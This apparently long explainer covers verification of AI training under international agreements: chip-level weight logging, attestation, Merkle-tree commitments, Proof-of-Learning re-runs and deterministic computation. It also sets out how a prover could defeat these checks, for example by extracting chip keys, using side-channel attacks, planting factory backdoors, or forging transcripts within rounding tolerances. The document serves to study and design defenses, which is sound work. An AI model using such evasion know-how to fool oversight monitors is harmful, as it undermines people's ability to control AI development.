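The prover can attack its own chips in a private laboratory for as long as it likes, destroying many of them while it learns to extract the private key from one. With that key, it can sign a false log on an ordinary computer, and the verifier will find the signature valid. Shavit reports that hardware security specialists generally believe someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat both its attestation and its firmware checks. The threat models for Nvidia's confidential computing and Caliptra both exclude attacks that open up the chip.

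In October 2025, researchers showed that an attacker can extract attestation keys even from fully updated servers with Intel and AMD processors, according to The Hacker News (2025). They concluded that an attacker with these keys could also defeat Nvidia's confidential computing and run AI programs without its protection. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

The result matters for logging because Nvidia's confidential computing works only with a protected host processor. Shavit also suggests that an accelerator without attestation hardware could be permanently paired with a host processor that manages the logging. The log would then be no more secure than the host's key.

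Earlier attempts to secure chips have had mixed results. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 flaws found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. But publicly known methods for bypassing secure boot on iPhones now work only on phones with software several years out of date.

Because each chip has its own key, a prover that extracts one key can forge only that chip's log. To hide a run on 5,000 accelerators, it would have to repeat the attack on every chip with an incriminating entry. Ansari argues that even a state with specialised laboratories could not afford to probe or alter thousands of chips one by one. He is more concerned about a backdoor added during design or manufacture, which would be in every chip.

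### Inspecting the chips themselves

Shavit's answer to physical attacks is to have inspectors examine a random sample of chips. Most attacks on hardware, he argues, damage the chip in ways that the prover could hardly hide, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. For each chip in the sample, the inspector takes three steps:

1. Compare its serial number with the one the verifier asked for. This confirms that it is the selected chip and that the prover has not secretly sold it.
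2. Read the log and take out the snapshot hashes, to be checked against the training transcripts that the prover has reported.
3. Examine the logging mechanism, including the parts that check firmware signatures, for physical tampering.

Inspectors can do this at the data centre, or the prover can send the chips to a neutral site. A company that doesn't want foreign inspectors in its buildings may prefer sending them to a neutral site. Accelerators usually sit in servers that are easy to remove, and the prover can take out the storage drives before shipping the servers.

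The third step works less well against attacks that leave the chip intact. Caliptra's specification lists many, such as measuring a chip's power use or radio emissions, or disturbing its electrical supply, all without removing the lid of the package. An inspector who looked only at the chip might find nothing wrong. Seals on the server and cameras in the data centre could show that somebody had access to the chip. Scher and Thiergart count both among the tamper-evident measures, some of which inspectors could add to existing chips.

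Finding a backdoor added at the factory takes a more destructive inspection. Baker and colleagues describe removing a chip's layers one at a time, scanning each with an electron microscope and comparing the result with the published design. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Inspectors could save time by examining a different layer in each of many copies of the chip, but this would destroy every copy.

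### How soon it could work

Scher and Thiergart estimate one to five years for on-chip weight logging, assuming a political effort comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their "medium" rating means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining technical problems in a year. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. Ansari's ratings describe how mature the technology is, and he chose the more cautious rating where his sources disagreed.

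| Component | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Logging weights on the chip | Medium, 1–5 years | Needs research; rated together with other proofs of training |
| Confidential computing | Medium, 1–4 years | Needs research before use in governance |
| Signing and attestation | Medium, 1–3 years for secure signing on the chip | Near-term for commercial use; needs research to withstand states |
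| Tamper-evident chips | High, 1–5 years | No separate rating |
| Physical inspection | Possible at once, given access to data centres | Deployable now |

The two assessments are compatible, since a mechanism can lack a prototype today and still be a few years' work for a well-funded team. According to both, current chips are also not secure enough against a state that possesses them. Extending protection from one accelerator to eight, and then to a rack, removes one of Ansari's objections but does little to protect chips in a state's possession. Baker and colleagues also expect the current and next generations of AI chips to fall short. Manufacturers can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but they usually can't fix hardware flaws after the chip leaves the factory. A serious hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of accelerators before the verifier could rely on their logs.

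## Committing to training data, code and checkpoints

A verifier can't tell from the weight shard behind a logged hash whether the model was trained on medical journals or hacking manuals, or how much longer training continued after the snapshot. The verifier has to get this information from the prover's training transcript.

### What the transcript contains

Shavit's proposed transcript must let someone else load one checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training and arrive close to the following checkpoint. Repeating the training exactly requires more details. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the chip model, the division of work among chips, the software versions and the batch size, all of which affect rounding.

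| Part of the transcript | What it includes | Why a repetition needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Training program, error measure, software versions, custom routines | It determines how an error changes the weights |
| Settings | Model size and structure, step sizes, batch size, number formats, chip model and layout | The same data with another step size gives other weights |
| Random seeds | Seeds for the starting weights, the shuffling of the data and random choices during training | Another seed gives another run |
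| Data | Every batch, in the order of use | Order changes the final weights |
| Checkpoints | Weights, optimizer state and position in the data | They are the starting points for repeating a stretch |

Checkpoints need the *optimizer state* because the weights alone don't determine the next step. Many training methods move each weight according to a running average of its recent slopes, which is part of that state. Suppose a method subtracts 0.05 times this average from the weight. If a weight is 0.9 in two runs, but its average is −4 in the first and −1 in the second, the next step raises it to 1.1 in the first run and 0.95 in the second.

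The code needs a length limit. Otherwise, a prover could write forbidden training examples into the code and declare a harmless dataset. Liu and Sharma set such a limit on the training step, so the information in the model has to come from the declared data.

An honest developer already has much of this material. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) write in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a developer only has to fix the data order and the starting seed, and store the seeds used during training. Shavit is more cautious and calls making runs repeatable a real technical challenge, especially when several models train together.

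### One hash for a billion batches

The verifier will want to examine only a small part of the data. If the prover hashed the whole dataset as a single file, it would have to produce the whole file to open any part of it. A *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. The prover hashes every batch, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until only one hash remains, the *root*. Here is a tree for eight batches, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

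| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | 95ea |
| Groups of four | 1–4: f36c; 5–8: 2d91 |
| Pairs | 1–2: 4a6d; 3–4: d915; 5–6: 72be; 7–8: a803 |
| Batches | 1: b70e; 2: 19c4; 3: e852; 4: 0fa3; 5: 63d9; 6: c21b; 7: 8e47; 8: 57f0 |

The prover hands over only the root, 95ea. Months later, the verifier asks for batch 6. The prover brings that batch to the trusted cluster, along with three hashes: 63d9 for batch 5, a803 for batches 7–8 and f36c for batches 1–4. The cluster then works its way up the tree:

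1. It hashes batch 6 and gets c21b.
2. It joins 63d9 and c21b, hashes the result and gets 72be.
3. It joins 72be and a803, hashes the result and gets 2d91.
4. It joins f36c and 2d91, hashes the result and gets 95ea, the root.

The match proves that this batch was sixth in the committed order. Another batch, or the same batch in another position, would produce a different root. The prover doesn't have to reveal the other seven batches. Doubling the number of batches adds one hash to the proof, so opening one batch out of a billion takes 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

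In Shavit's procedure, the prover gives the verifier a hash of every data item. Each item needs its own secret random number, or the verifier could recognise well-known documents by their hashes. Liu and Sharma want outsiders to be able to recognise the data, so their system records a simpler hash of every short sequence of tokens as well as a secure hash of each batch. Outsiders can compare the simpler hashes with hashes of, for example, the questions in a published test.

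A tree of checkpoints can also show where two training runs first differ. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, an auditor repeats the training and builds its own tree from the weights. If the two roots differ, the parties compare the hashes one level down and follow the earliest difference. With 1,024 checkpoints, they reach the first disputed one in ten comparisons. The method requires bit-identical results from both sides, so the paper also presents a way to control rounding differences.

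### Committing before training

A commitment binds the prover only from the moment it is made. Suppose a chip logs a snapshot on 9 April and the prover commits to its training transcript in June. The prover can't change the transcript after that, but it has already had two months to study the logged shard and look for harmless data that could have produced it.

Shavit suggests that the prover commit to its settings and data at the start of training, and that the chip's firmware log this commitment. The order of the log entries then shows that the commitment preceded the snapshot. When the prover commits, it does not know which weights the training will produce or when the chip will record them, so it cannot design a false transcript to match. Shavit also suggests that verifiers keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. A prover that commits only after the snapshot would still not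 know those tests.

The prover could try a rehearsal. It would train the forbidden model on chips outside the system, learn roughly which weights to expect, and design false data before repeating the run on logged chips. Choi and colleagues make this harder by deriving the order of the data from the data itself. The prover hashes every item, joins the hashes, adds a 32-bit number of its choice and hashes the result:

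seed = H( H(item 1), H(item 2), …, H(last item), chosen number )

Public generators turn this seed into the starting weights and the data order. If the prover changes one bit of one document, the whole dataset gets a new order. The prover therefore can't design an example to push the weights in a chosen direction at a particular step. Choi and colleagues know of no way to make examples that would do this wherever they fell in the order, but they have not proved that none exists.

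A prover might also log several commitments and later open the most convenient one. To prevent this, the verifier could require an explanation for every commitment. Liu and Sharma's protocol gives each run a one-time number and treats an abandoned run as a failure. That would be too strict for a large laboratory, where engineers stop and restart runs and change the data partway through. The laboratory would need to log each change before it took effect. Choi and colleagues allow for data that arrives in stages by giving each new dataset its own seed. Each dataset must be large enough that the prover can't try different orders until it finds a useful one.

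*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes publishing one hash before training. The hash would cover a private description of the training procedure and the roots of two hash trees, one of the data and one of the starting weights. It would go on a public ledger so that anyone could see when it was published. The verifier would issue a challenge to the cluster at the start to connect the commitment to the machines, whereas Shavit relies on the chip's log for this.

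Even an early commitment may be false, and the verifier can discover this only by testing the transcript against the weights.

### Starting weights from a short seed

A rule that limits the compute of each training run gives the prover an incentive to report one long run as several shorter ones. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, a prover could report a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP as five runs of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each reported run after the first would start from the final weights of the previous one, which the prover would falsely describe as random starting weights.

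Shavit's remedy is to require every run to start from weights that a known generator produces from a short seed. The verifier runs the generator with the declared seed and compares the result with the declared starting weights. In the example, only the first of the five runs would pass. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion starting points, a negligible fraction of the possible values of even a small shard, so none of them will happen to match weights that have already been trained. A seed as long as the weights could be used to encode the old weights.

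Earlier proposals used a looser check. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, considers a developer that trains on private data before training on the trust's data. To detect this, the paper suggests a statistical test of whether the starting weights look random. Choi and colleagues point out that such tests still let a dishonest developer choose convenient starting weights.

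Many legitimate runs start from an existing model, for example to adapt it to medicine. The prover would then have to attach the earlier run's transcript so that the verifier could trace the weights back to a seed and add up the compute. If the original model came from another developer, the prover might not have that transcript, and the rules would need to cover such models.

### When the model generates its own training data

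In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data during the run. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a small example, in which a model learns to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker can prove that a program meets its specification. The model makes eight attempts at each of the 16 tasks in a batch, so the checker scores up to 128 attempts per batch. The prover could commit in advance to the 618 training tasks, the checker and the settings, but not to the attempts, because they depend on the model's weights at that point in the run.

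The verifier can't reliably regenerate every attempt from the starting weights and seeds, because a rounding difference can change one token, which changes the rest of the attempt, its score and the next update. *Composition-RL* (2026), which trains models on mathematics problems, corrects for differences between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them. It also filters out uninformative problems during the run, so a list of problems made beforehand doesn't show which ones affected the weights. If its batch size of 256 refers to problems, then with eight answers per problem, each batch has 2,048 answers of up to 16,000 tokens each.

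Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to this kind of training, and Choi and colleagues exclude it from their protocol. A prover could instead commit at every step:

1. Before generation, it hashes the current weights, the chosen tasks and the random seeds.
2. Before the update, it builds a hash tree of all the answers and scores, including those it discards, and adds the root to the record.
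3. After the update, it hashes the new weights and optimizer state and links the record to the previous one.

The chip could log the latest hash in this chain with each snapshot, which would fix the whole history up to that point. Liu and Sharma use a similar structure, in which records link each batch to the state before and after its update, and an opening record fixes the code and starting state. They tested this on ordinary language-model training, but not on reinforcement learning.

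Step-by-step commitment gives weaker protection than commitment in advance, because the prover knows the current weights when it commits to a batch and could invent answers that push the weights towards a chosen target. But the verifier can test whether the declared model would plausibly have written those answers, which it can't do with text from books or websites. The verifier can also rerun a scoring program such as the Dafny checker. If a second neural network does the scoring, the transcript must include that network's weights. If the score comes from a person or a live website, the verifier may have only the prover's record of it.

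Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider reinforcement learning increasingly important to the most capable models, although initial training on existing data still uses the largest single block of compute. Their protocol does not yet cover reinforcement learning. Without step-by-step records, a verifier might account for most of a model's compute and still be unable to check compliance with a rule such as Shavit's example, a limit on reinforcement learning for code.

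### Who holds the data

Cankaya proposes a rule that could cover both kinds of training because it doesn't require the prover to know the data in advance. Developers would report their models during and after training, and commit every checkpoint and the data used to train it to at least one independent governing body. The rule also covers *scaffolds*, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. The rule is one of five examples of what the United States, China and other countries might agree on.

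Shavit and Cankaya divide the material in much the same way:

| Material | Holder | How long | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and checkpoints | Prover | Until inspection (Shavit); as long as needed (Cankaya) | Nothing directly |
| Hashes | Prover and verifier | As long as checks remain possible | All the hashes |
| Opened samples | Trusted cluster | During the check | Nothing directly |
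| Result | Prover and verifier | No set limit | Pass or fail, and in Cankaya's design the hashes concerned |

In Cankaya's design, the secure computers that run the check are in the prover's own data centre, so confidential files never leave it, even in encrypted form. If the prover can't produce a file that matches a challenged hash, it fails the check. Cankaya wants verifiers to be able to re-examine old records with newer software, which favours keeping files for a long time. But a single checkpoint may take up terabytes, and neither proposal specifies a retention period.

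The commitments don't show whether the prover has left out a checkpoint or an entire run. Shavit relies on the chips' snapshots to reveal such gaps, while Cankaya relies mainly on devices that hash network traffic.

The verifier may also need information about the files to decide which ones to challenge. In Cankaya's scheme, the prover can attach labels, which the secure computers can check later. Shavit expects that the prover may have to disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints, so the verifier can identify suspicious segments of training. The prover could support these figures with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would confirm the distance between two hashed checkpoints without revealing either of them.

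## Re-running parts of a declared training run to check a snapshot

A committed transcript can still describe a training run that never took place. The most direct test is to load one of its checkpoints, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether the resulting weights match those in the transcript. If a chip took a snapshot during that stretch, the repetition should also produce weights close to those in the logged shard. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, and on real hardware it might not reach the same weights. The proposals therefore involve repeating only selected segments.

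### Proof-of-Learning

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) already described the basic procedure, in which the trainer saves checkpoints and puts hashes of the data in a hash tree, and an outside party later chooses which transitions between checkpoints to check. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this approach into a tested protocol. They wanted to settle disputes over stolen models, where a thief would have the finished weights but not the training history, and to check training that a company outsources to computers it doesn't control.

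In their protocol, the trainer saves the weights every *k* steps and records the data and settings for each step. If *W*ₜ is the checkpoint after step *t*, the verifier loads it, repeats the next *k* steps and obtains its own result, *W*′ₜ₊ₖ. It accepts the segment if

d(*W*′ₜ₊ₖ, *W*ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. A common measure is the Euclidean distance: take the difference for each weight, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. In the earlier three-weight example, the repetition differed from the original only in the third weight, 1.0483 instead of 1.0482, so the distance is 0.0001. With a tolerance of 0.001, the segment passes. If the third weight had come out as 1.0582, the distance would be 0.01 and the segment would fail.

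The tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest repetition but smaller than the distance between two models trained independently. To see how large the gap between these is, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on 50,000 pictures for 200 passes of 390 steps each, or 78,000 steps in total. They then repeated the training with the same starting weights, data order and settings.

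| What they repeated | Largest error, as a share of the distance between two independently trained models |
|---|---|
| One step at a time, each from a saved checkpoint | 0.1% |
| The whole run from the starting weights | 95.5% |
| The whole run, with the software's deterministic settings switched on | 56.9% |

Repeating the whole run produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated one would be. Single steps reproduced almost perfectly, so the protocol checks short segments, each starting from a checkpoint the trainer saved. Even when a segment covered a full pass over the training data (390 steps), the reproduction error stayed well below the distance between unrelated models. The deterministic settings made training take much more compute and lowered the network's accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not reduce the reproduction error on a larger network,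 ResNet-50.

The verifier also tests whether the first checkpoint looks like random starting weights. This test is sensitive enough that ResNet-20 failed it after an average of seven training steps.

### Which segments to repeat

Jia and colleagues check the segments in which the weights moved furthest. A dishonest developer might take the early part of a harmless run and attach someone else's finished model to the end. The record would be genuine except for one jump in the weights where the two were joined. In their tests, this jump was about as large as the distance between unrelated models, and far larger than any real training step. Checking the largest step in each pass through the training data would find it. Checking 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

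The amount of training that has to be repeated depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. If the trainer saves one checkpoint per pass, checking one segment per pass means repeating the entire run. Saving a checkpoint every 39 steps reduces this to a tenth of the run, but the trainer has to store ten times as many checkpoints.

Random selection works better when much of the record is false. If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated, a random sample of *n* segments has a probability of about 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ of including at least one of them. When *s* is 5 per cent, a sample of 45 segments has a 90 per cent chance. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, a sample of the same size has a 4.5 per cent chance of including it. A verifier would therefore want to check both the largest changes and a random sample. Jia and colleagues also suggest adding random checks, since a cheat who knows the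 verifier checks only the largest changes can plan around that rule.

*SciCheck* selects segments at random, using a number generated only after the trainer has committed its checkpoints. In its experiments, on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, re-running segments exposed fabricated runs that no statistical test could distinguish from honest ones. The formula assumes that the trainer commits to the whole run before learning which segments the verifier will check. To save storage, the verifier in *SciCheck* announces its choices after each pass and lets the trainer delete the other checkpoints, which weakens this protection.

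Jia et al. argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model, but part of the argument rested on a conjecture. In 2022, Zhang et al. and Fang et al. showed that false records can pass the original check with less computation than honest training requires. Fang et al. recommended relying more on cryptography until researchers better understand how noise affects training.

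### Shavit's harder problem

Shavit needs a stronger test, called *Proof-of-Training-Transcript* in the paper. The test must show that the prover has handed over the history of the run that actually took place on the chip, or one very close to it.

The definition starts with a true transcript *T*, which consists of the settings, the ordered data and the checkpoints, and with the weights *w* that the run produced. A protocol consists of rules *R*, which the prover follows when training and reporting, and a test *V*, which the verifier applies. It has to meet three conditions:

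1. **True transcripts pass.** The probability that *V*(*T*, *w*) accepts is greater than 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
2. **Checking is affordable.** *V* takes at most time *J*.
3. **Faking is expensive.** No method *A* that takes less than time *F* can turn *T* into a spoofed transcript *A*(*T*) that *V* accepts with a probability greater than 1 − δ₂.

For example, if a protocol checks a run in a hundredth of its training time and makes every successful fake take ten times as long as the training, *J* is 0.01 and *F* is 10, measured in training runs.

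If δ₂ were 0.05, the third condition would allow a fake that took little compute to make and passed 94 per cent of the time. To catch at least nine in ten such fakes, the parties would have to set δ₂ to 0.9.

A transcript counts as spoofed only if it differs from the true one by at least δ₃ data items added or removed, or by at least δ₄ in its settings. These thresholds have to fit the rule that the verifier is enforcing. If 1,000 documents about computer break-ins would violate an agreement, a protocol that ignores differences of up to 5,000 documents is not sensitive enough to enforce it.

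Proof-of-Learning assumes that a cheater doesn't know the order of the data or the random seeds. Shavit's prover ran the true training and has all of its records, so it can edit a real history instead of inventing one. A high cost of forgery is also a weaker deterrent for Shavit's prover. Under Proof-of-Learning, a cheater who spends as much as honest training would cost gains nothing. But a state that wants a forbidden model might pay for the training twice, once to build the model and once to produce a false transcript, which would defeat the verifier regardless of what it cost.

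Shavit does not propose a protocol that provably meets the definition, but hopes that keeping some of the verifier's tests secret will deter cheating even if the tests are only rules of thumb.

### Matching one shard instead of a whole model

Proof-of-Learning compares complete sets of weights, but a chip's snapshot contains only one shard. In the earlier example, that shard holds 1.1 billion of the model's 70 billion weights, so the distance test against the snapshot covers less than 2 per cent of the model. The other weights come from the prover's own checkpoints, and the verifier can test only whether each checkpoint leads to the next.

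Shavit's intuition that this makes forgery no easier rests partly on a comparison with Proof-of-Learning. A cheat who invents the surrounding network has no true transcript for it, and so faces something like the original Proof-of-Learning problem. But researchers have beaten the original check, so the comparison supports the intuition less than it seems to. Snapshots from several chips would make forgery harder, since a single false history would have to match different shards at different moments.

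### Why identical runs drift apart

Computers store most numbers in a fixed number of digits and round after each calculation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding the first two gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the chip first adds −65,504 and 1, the result should be −65,503, which the format cannot represent, so the chip rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

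Training consists largely of such sums, and several things can change their order or rounding:

- **The chip model.** When an Nvidia A100 multiplies small blocks of 16-bit numbers, it adds eight products to the running total and then the next eight. The H100 adds all sixteen at once and keeps one more bit of precision while doing so.
- **The software version.** Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that changing from one version of Nvidia's software to another altered a language model's intermediate results by 1 to 5 per cent.
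- **The amount of work in a batch.** Software libraries choose different routines for different batch sizes, and these routines add the numbers in different orders.
- **Timing.** In some routines, many parts of the chip add to the same total as soon as they finish their share of the work. The order then depends on tiny delays that nobody can reproduce.

The first three produce the same bits if the conditions are the same, and only timing is truly random. When Cankaya ran trained models with all the conditions fixed, the results were identical to the last bit, even on different chips of the same type, except in a few routines that depended on timing.

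Training uses such routines more often. They can occur in the *backward pass*, the part of a training step that calculates how to change each weight, and when chips combine their results. FlashAttention-3, a widely used routine, has versions of the backward pass that depend on timing, but also offers a deterministic option.

A difference in the last digit of one weight slightly changes the error computed at the next step, which changes every weight updated in that step. Jia and colleagues model this noise as a small random addition at each step. In their model, the number of possible training paths grows exponentially with the number of steps.

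### What a tolerance lets through

The tolerance has to cover differences between the prover's hardware and the cluster that repeats the work, as well as random noise.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a distance combines a huge number of differences into one number, so more than one checkpoint can fall below the threshold. Suppose rounding shifts each of a shard's 1.1 billion weights by about 0.00001. The Euclidean distance between an honest re-run and the snapshot is then about 0.33, and the verifier might set the threshold at 0.5. But a result with 1,000 weights off by a further 0.01 would have a distance of about 0.46 and would also pass.

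Short segments keep the re-run close to an honest prover's results, but each one starts from the prover's own checkpoint. A dishonest prover can therefore deviate by up to the full tolerance in every segment, and these small deviations can add up over a long run. Cankaya also worries that a prover could alter its software to do extra, undeclared work and blame the changed results on rounding.

The parties must also agree on a tolerance. According to Jia and colleagues, the right one depends on the hardware, the network, the data, the settings and the distance between checkpoints. A prover has reason to argue for a generous one. In *SciCheck*, the verifier sets the tolerance by repeating segments of its own reference run. For a very large model, the verifier could instead repeat a few segments several times in the trusted cluster and measure the spread of the results.

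### Making the repetition exact

If a repetition produced exactly the same bits, the auditor wouldn't need a tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* (Srivastava et al., 2024) describes one way to achieve this, which is to record how the original computation rounded its numbers. The trainer calculates with extra digits and then rounds each intermediate result to the normal precision, which removes most of the small differences between chips. Differences can remain when a number is close to a rounding boundary. For example, one chip might get 0.12349999 and another 0.12350001, which round to 0.123 and 0.124. In such cases, the trainer records whether it rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds the same way. In the paper's tests, this method repeated training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, for networks of 23 million and 117 million weights.

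Other developers fix the order of the additions in software. Gensyn, which wants to train models on computers belonging to many different owners, offers a library called RepOps that it says gives bit-for-bit identical results on hardware ranging from data-centre chips to laptops. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released software in 2025 that gives the same result for a request regardless of how many other requests the chip is processing. In 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built software for its V4 model whose calculations are deterministic and whose results don't depend on batch size. According to Cankaya, developers of the largest models already prefer deterministic routines for training, because these make runs more stable and easier to reproduce.

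Cankaya instead leaves the prover's software unchanged. For models in use, the prover records the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and the size of each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. With this information, the verifier can repeat the computation on the same type of chip, or imitate the chip's rounding on ordinary processors. Cankaya built a program that imitates the rounding for a language model with 4 billion weights. On one of the model's attention blocks, the program matched all 71 million intermediate numbers that Cankaya compared.

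Badash and colleagues do the same for matrix multiplication alone, the operation that accounts for most of the computation in training. They designed small test calculations whose results reveal how a chip adds and rounds, and wrote a program for ordinary processors that follows the same rules. The program reproduced all 100,000 of their random test multiplications exactly. They have not yet used it to repeat the training of a whole model.

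| Method | Tested on | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's deterministic settings, as tested by Jia and colleagues in 2021 | Training small image networks | Much slower training, and over one percentage point of accuracy on ResNet-20 |
| Recorded rounding decisions | Training networks of up to 117 million weights | High storage costs, according to Badash and colleagues |
| Thinking Machines Lab's software | Running finished models | About 20% less output, according to Cankaya |
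| DeepSeek-V4's software | A leading large model | "Minimal" according to DeepSeek, as cited by Cankaya |
| Recording the conditions | Running finished models | One extra number for each batch |
| Imitating the chip on ordinary processors | Matrix multiplication and parts of language models | Slow for the verifier, no extra work for the prover's chips |

The overhead of reproducing results exactly has fallen a lot since 2021, but most of the evidence comes from running finished models, not training them. Cankaya's experiments did not cover the backward pass or the pooling of results during training. A single timing-dependent routine in the training software would break an exact match, and a software update can introduce one.

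Exact results for finished models would still help with reinforcement learning. If the verifier can regenerate each of the model's training answers from the recorded weights and random seed, the prover can't substitute other answers and blame rounding. Exact repetition would also prevent rounding differences from sending a token to a different expert in a mixture-of-experts model. Cankaya ran several such models and got identical results each time for all but one, whose compressed weight format needed a timing-dependent routine.

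If a re-run reproduced the original computation exactly, the verifier could compare hashes directly. *EigenAI* (2026) uses this kind of check for finished models, accepting an answer as valid only if a re-run gives the same bytes. Its operators have to use fixed versions of Nvidia's software and switch off timing-dependent routines. For a training snapshot, the cluster could hash the shard from its own re-run and compare that hash with the one in the chip's log.

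A verifier that monitors many companies may still need tolerances for some of them. An exact comparison works if everyone uses the same hardware and deterministic software, but providers use different chips and their own routines. *DiFR* (2025), a method for checking the output of language models, uses statistical tests for this reason.

If training can be repeated exactly, rounding can't excuse a mismatch. An exact match proves that the declared data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next, but that alone does not meet Shavit's definition. A cheat would have to find different data that produced exactly the same bits, which seems far harder than matching within a tolerance, though nobody has proved how much harder. The verifier also has to trace the first checkpoint back to an acceptable start.

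### The check in a trusted cluster

The training is re-run in the trusted cluster to keep the prover's files secret. The verifier needs to know that the cluster runs the computation correctly, and the prover needs to know that the cluster has no connection to the outside world and keeps no data afterwards. Shavit suggests that a neutral third party could run the cluster, or that the two sides could oversee it together.

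For example, a chip may have logged a snapshot that the prover says came from step 41,230 of a run with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The check would go as follows:

1. The prover gives the verifier the logged hash and the hashes of the matching transcript.
2. The verifier selects the segment from step 41,000 to step 42,000, along with any other segments and data samples it wants to test.
3. The verifier sends the hashes of the selected items to the cluster, and the prover brings the files: the two checkpoints, the stored shard, the code, the settings and the data.
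4. The cluster hashes the files and stops if any hash doesn't match.
5. It loads the checkpoint from step 41,000, repeats 230 steps and takes out the slice of weights that the chip is supposed to have held. It measures the distance between this slice and the stored shard.
6. It continues to step 42,000 and compares the result with the second checkpoint. This shows whether the snapshot lies on the path between the two.
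7. If all the distances are within the tolerance, the cluster outputs "pass". Otherwise it outputs "fail".

A pass means only that the transcript is consistent with the snapshot. The cluster then runs agreed programs to check whether the training broke a rule, for instance by testing the finished model's hacking ability or searching a random sample of the training data. The prover must also approve these programs, because a verifier that could run any program would gradually learn the prover's secrets from the results.

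A failed check leads to an investigation and does not by itself prove guilt. If 1 per cent of honest transcripts fail, 1,000 checks of an honest prover will produce about ten failures. The investigators would need to repeat the segment, perhaps on other hardware, and look for a faulty chip or a missing setting before accusing anyone.

The cluster can be much smaller than the data centre that trained the model. In the earlier example, 1,024 accelerators held 16 copies of a model, each spread over 64 chips. A cluster of 64 similar chips could process the 16 shares of each batch one after another, although each step would take about 16 times as long. For an exact match, it would also have to add the 16 results in the same order as the original chips did.

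Shavit suggests building a separate cluster for each type of training chip, to avoid compatibility problems. Software that imitates a chip's rounding could make this unnecessary, at least for small samples. It would also let the verifier use simpler processors that are easier to inspect.

Rival states may not agree on any powerful chip that both can trust. Cankaya's more recent system overview describes a design that tries to do without one. In a room with no outside connection, fast processors repeat the computation, while small, simple computers hash the files, compare the results and control what information leaves the room. Security depends on the small computers, so each side has to secure only a small amount of hardware instead of trusting a whole cluster of advanced accelerators. If cryptographic proofs become efficient enough, they could replace the isolated room.

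The engineering firm Amodo Design tracks progress on systems that identify a chip's workload by repeating parts of it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises Amodo's assessment that the algorithms have advanced considerably. However, Amodo rates physical security, the reporting of results and the security of the servers that would repeat the work as not on track. Nobody has yet started organised attempts to defeat the repetition checks. A state would want to see such attempts before it relied on a "pass" from a rival's data centre.

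## Checking a snapshot without repeating the training

Re-running a segment of training requires accelerators like the prover's, or software that imitates them, on machines that both sides trust. In some cases the verifier can instead check the logged weights against a list of approved models, test which texts a checkpoint has memorized, or ask the prover for a cryptographic proof about the computation.

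### Looking up the weights in a list of approved models

An agreement might ban all training and let the parties run only the models on an agreed list. *Inference*, the running of a finished model, doesn't change the weights, so the verifier can compare the logged hash directly with the hashes of the approved models. The verifier also needs a record of which slice each chip held.

Under a limit on training, new weights are legal and appear after every step, so nobody can list them beforehand. The verifier therefore needs the transcript and the data to find out where the weights came from. Under a ban, any weights that aren't on the approved list are a violation, whatever their origin. The prover doesn't have to store each snapshot, because anyone with the approved weights can compute the expected hash. A company that wants to keep its weights secret can put only their hashes on the list,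 although somebody still has to examine each model before approving it.

Exact matching works only if the parties agree on a format, because the same model can be stored in memory in many forms. *Quantisation* stores weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. A weight of 0.9137 becomes 0.9140625 in bfloat16. In an 8-bit format with steps of 0.01, it becomes the whole number 91, which stands for 0.91, so the two versions of the model have unrelated hashes. If the agreement fixes the rounding rule, the verifier can produce the 8-bit version itself and add its hashes to the list. Otherwise, a cheat could pass off an altered model as a rounded one.

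Sharding causes a similar problem. A company might split the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example across four chips or eight, and nobody can work out the hash of an eighth of the weights from the hash of a quarter. One remedy is to hash small tiles of each matrix. At two bytes per weight, a tile of 512 by 1,024 weights takes up about a megabyte. The model would have some 134,000 tiles, and the list of their hashes would take up 4.3 megabytes. The verifier could then check any slice whose edges line up with tile edges. Inference software also transposes matrices, pads their rows and joins several matrices into one, so the firmware would have to restore a standard order before hashing, or the parties would have to approve particular loading programs.

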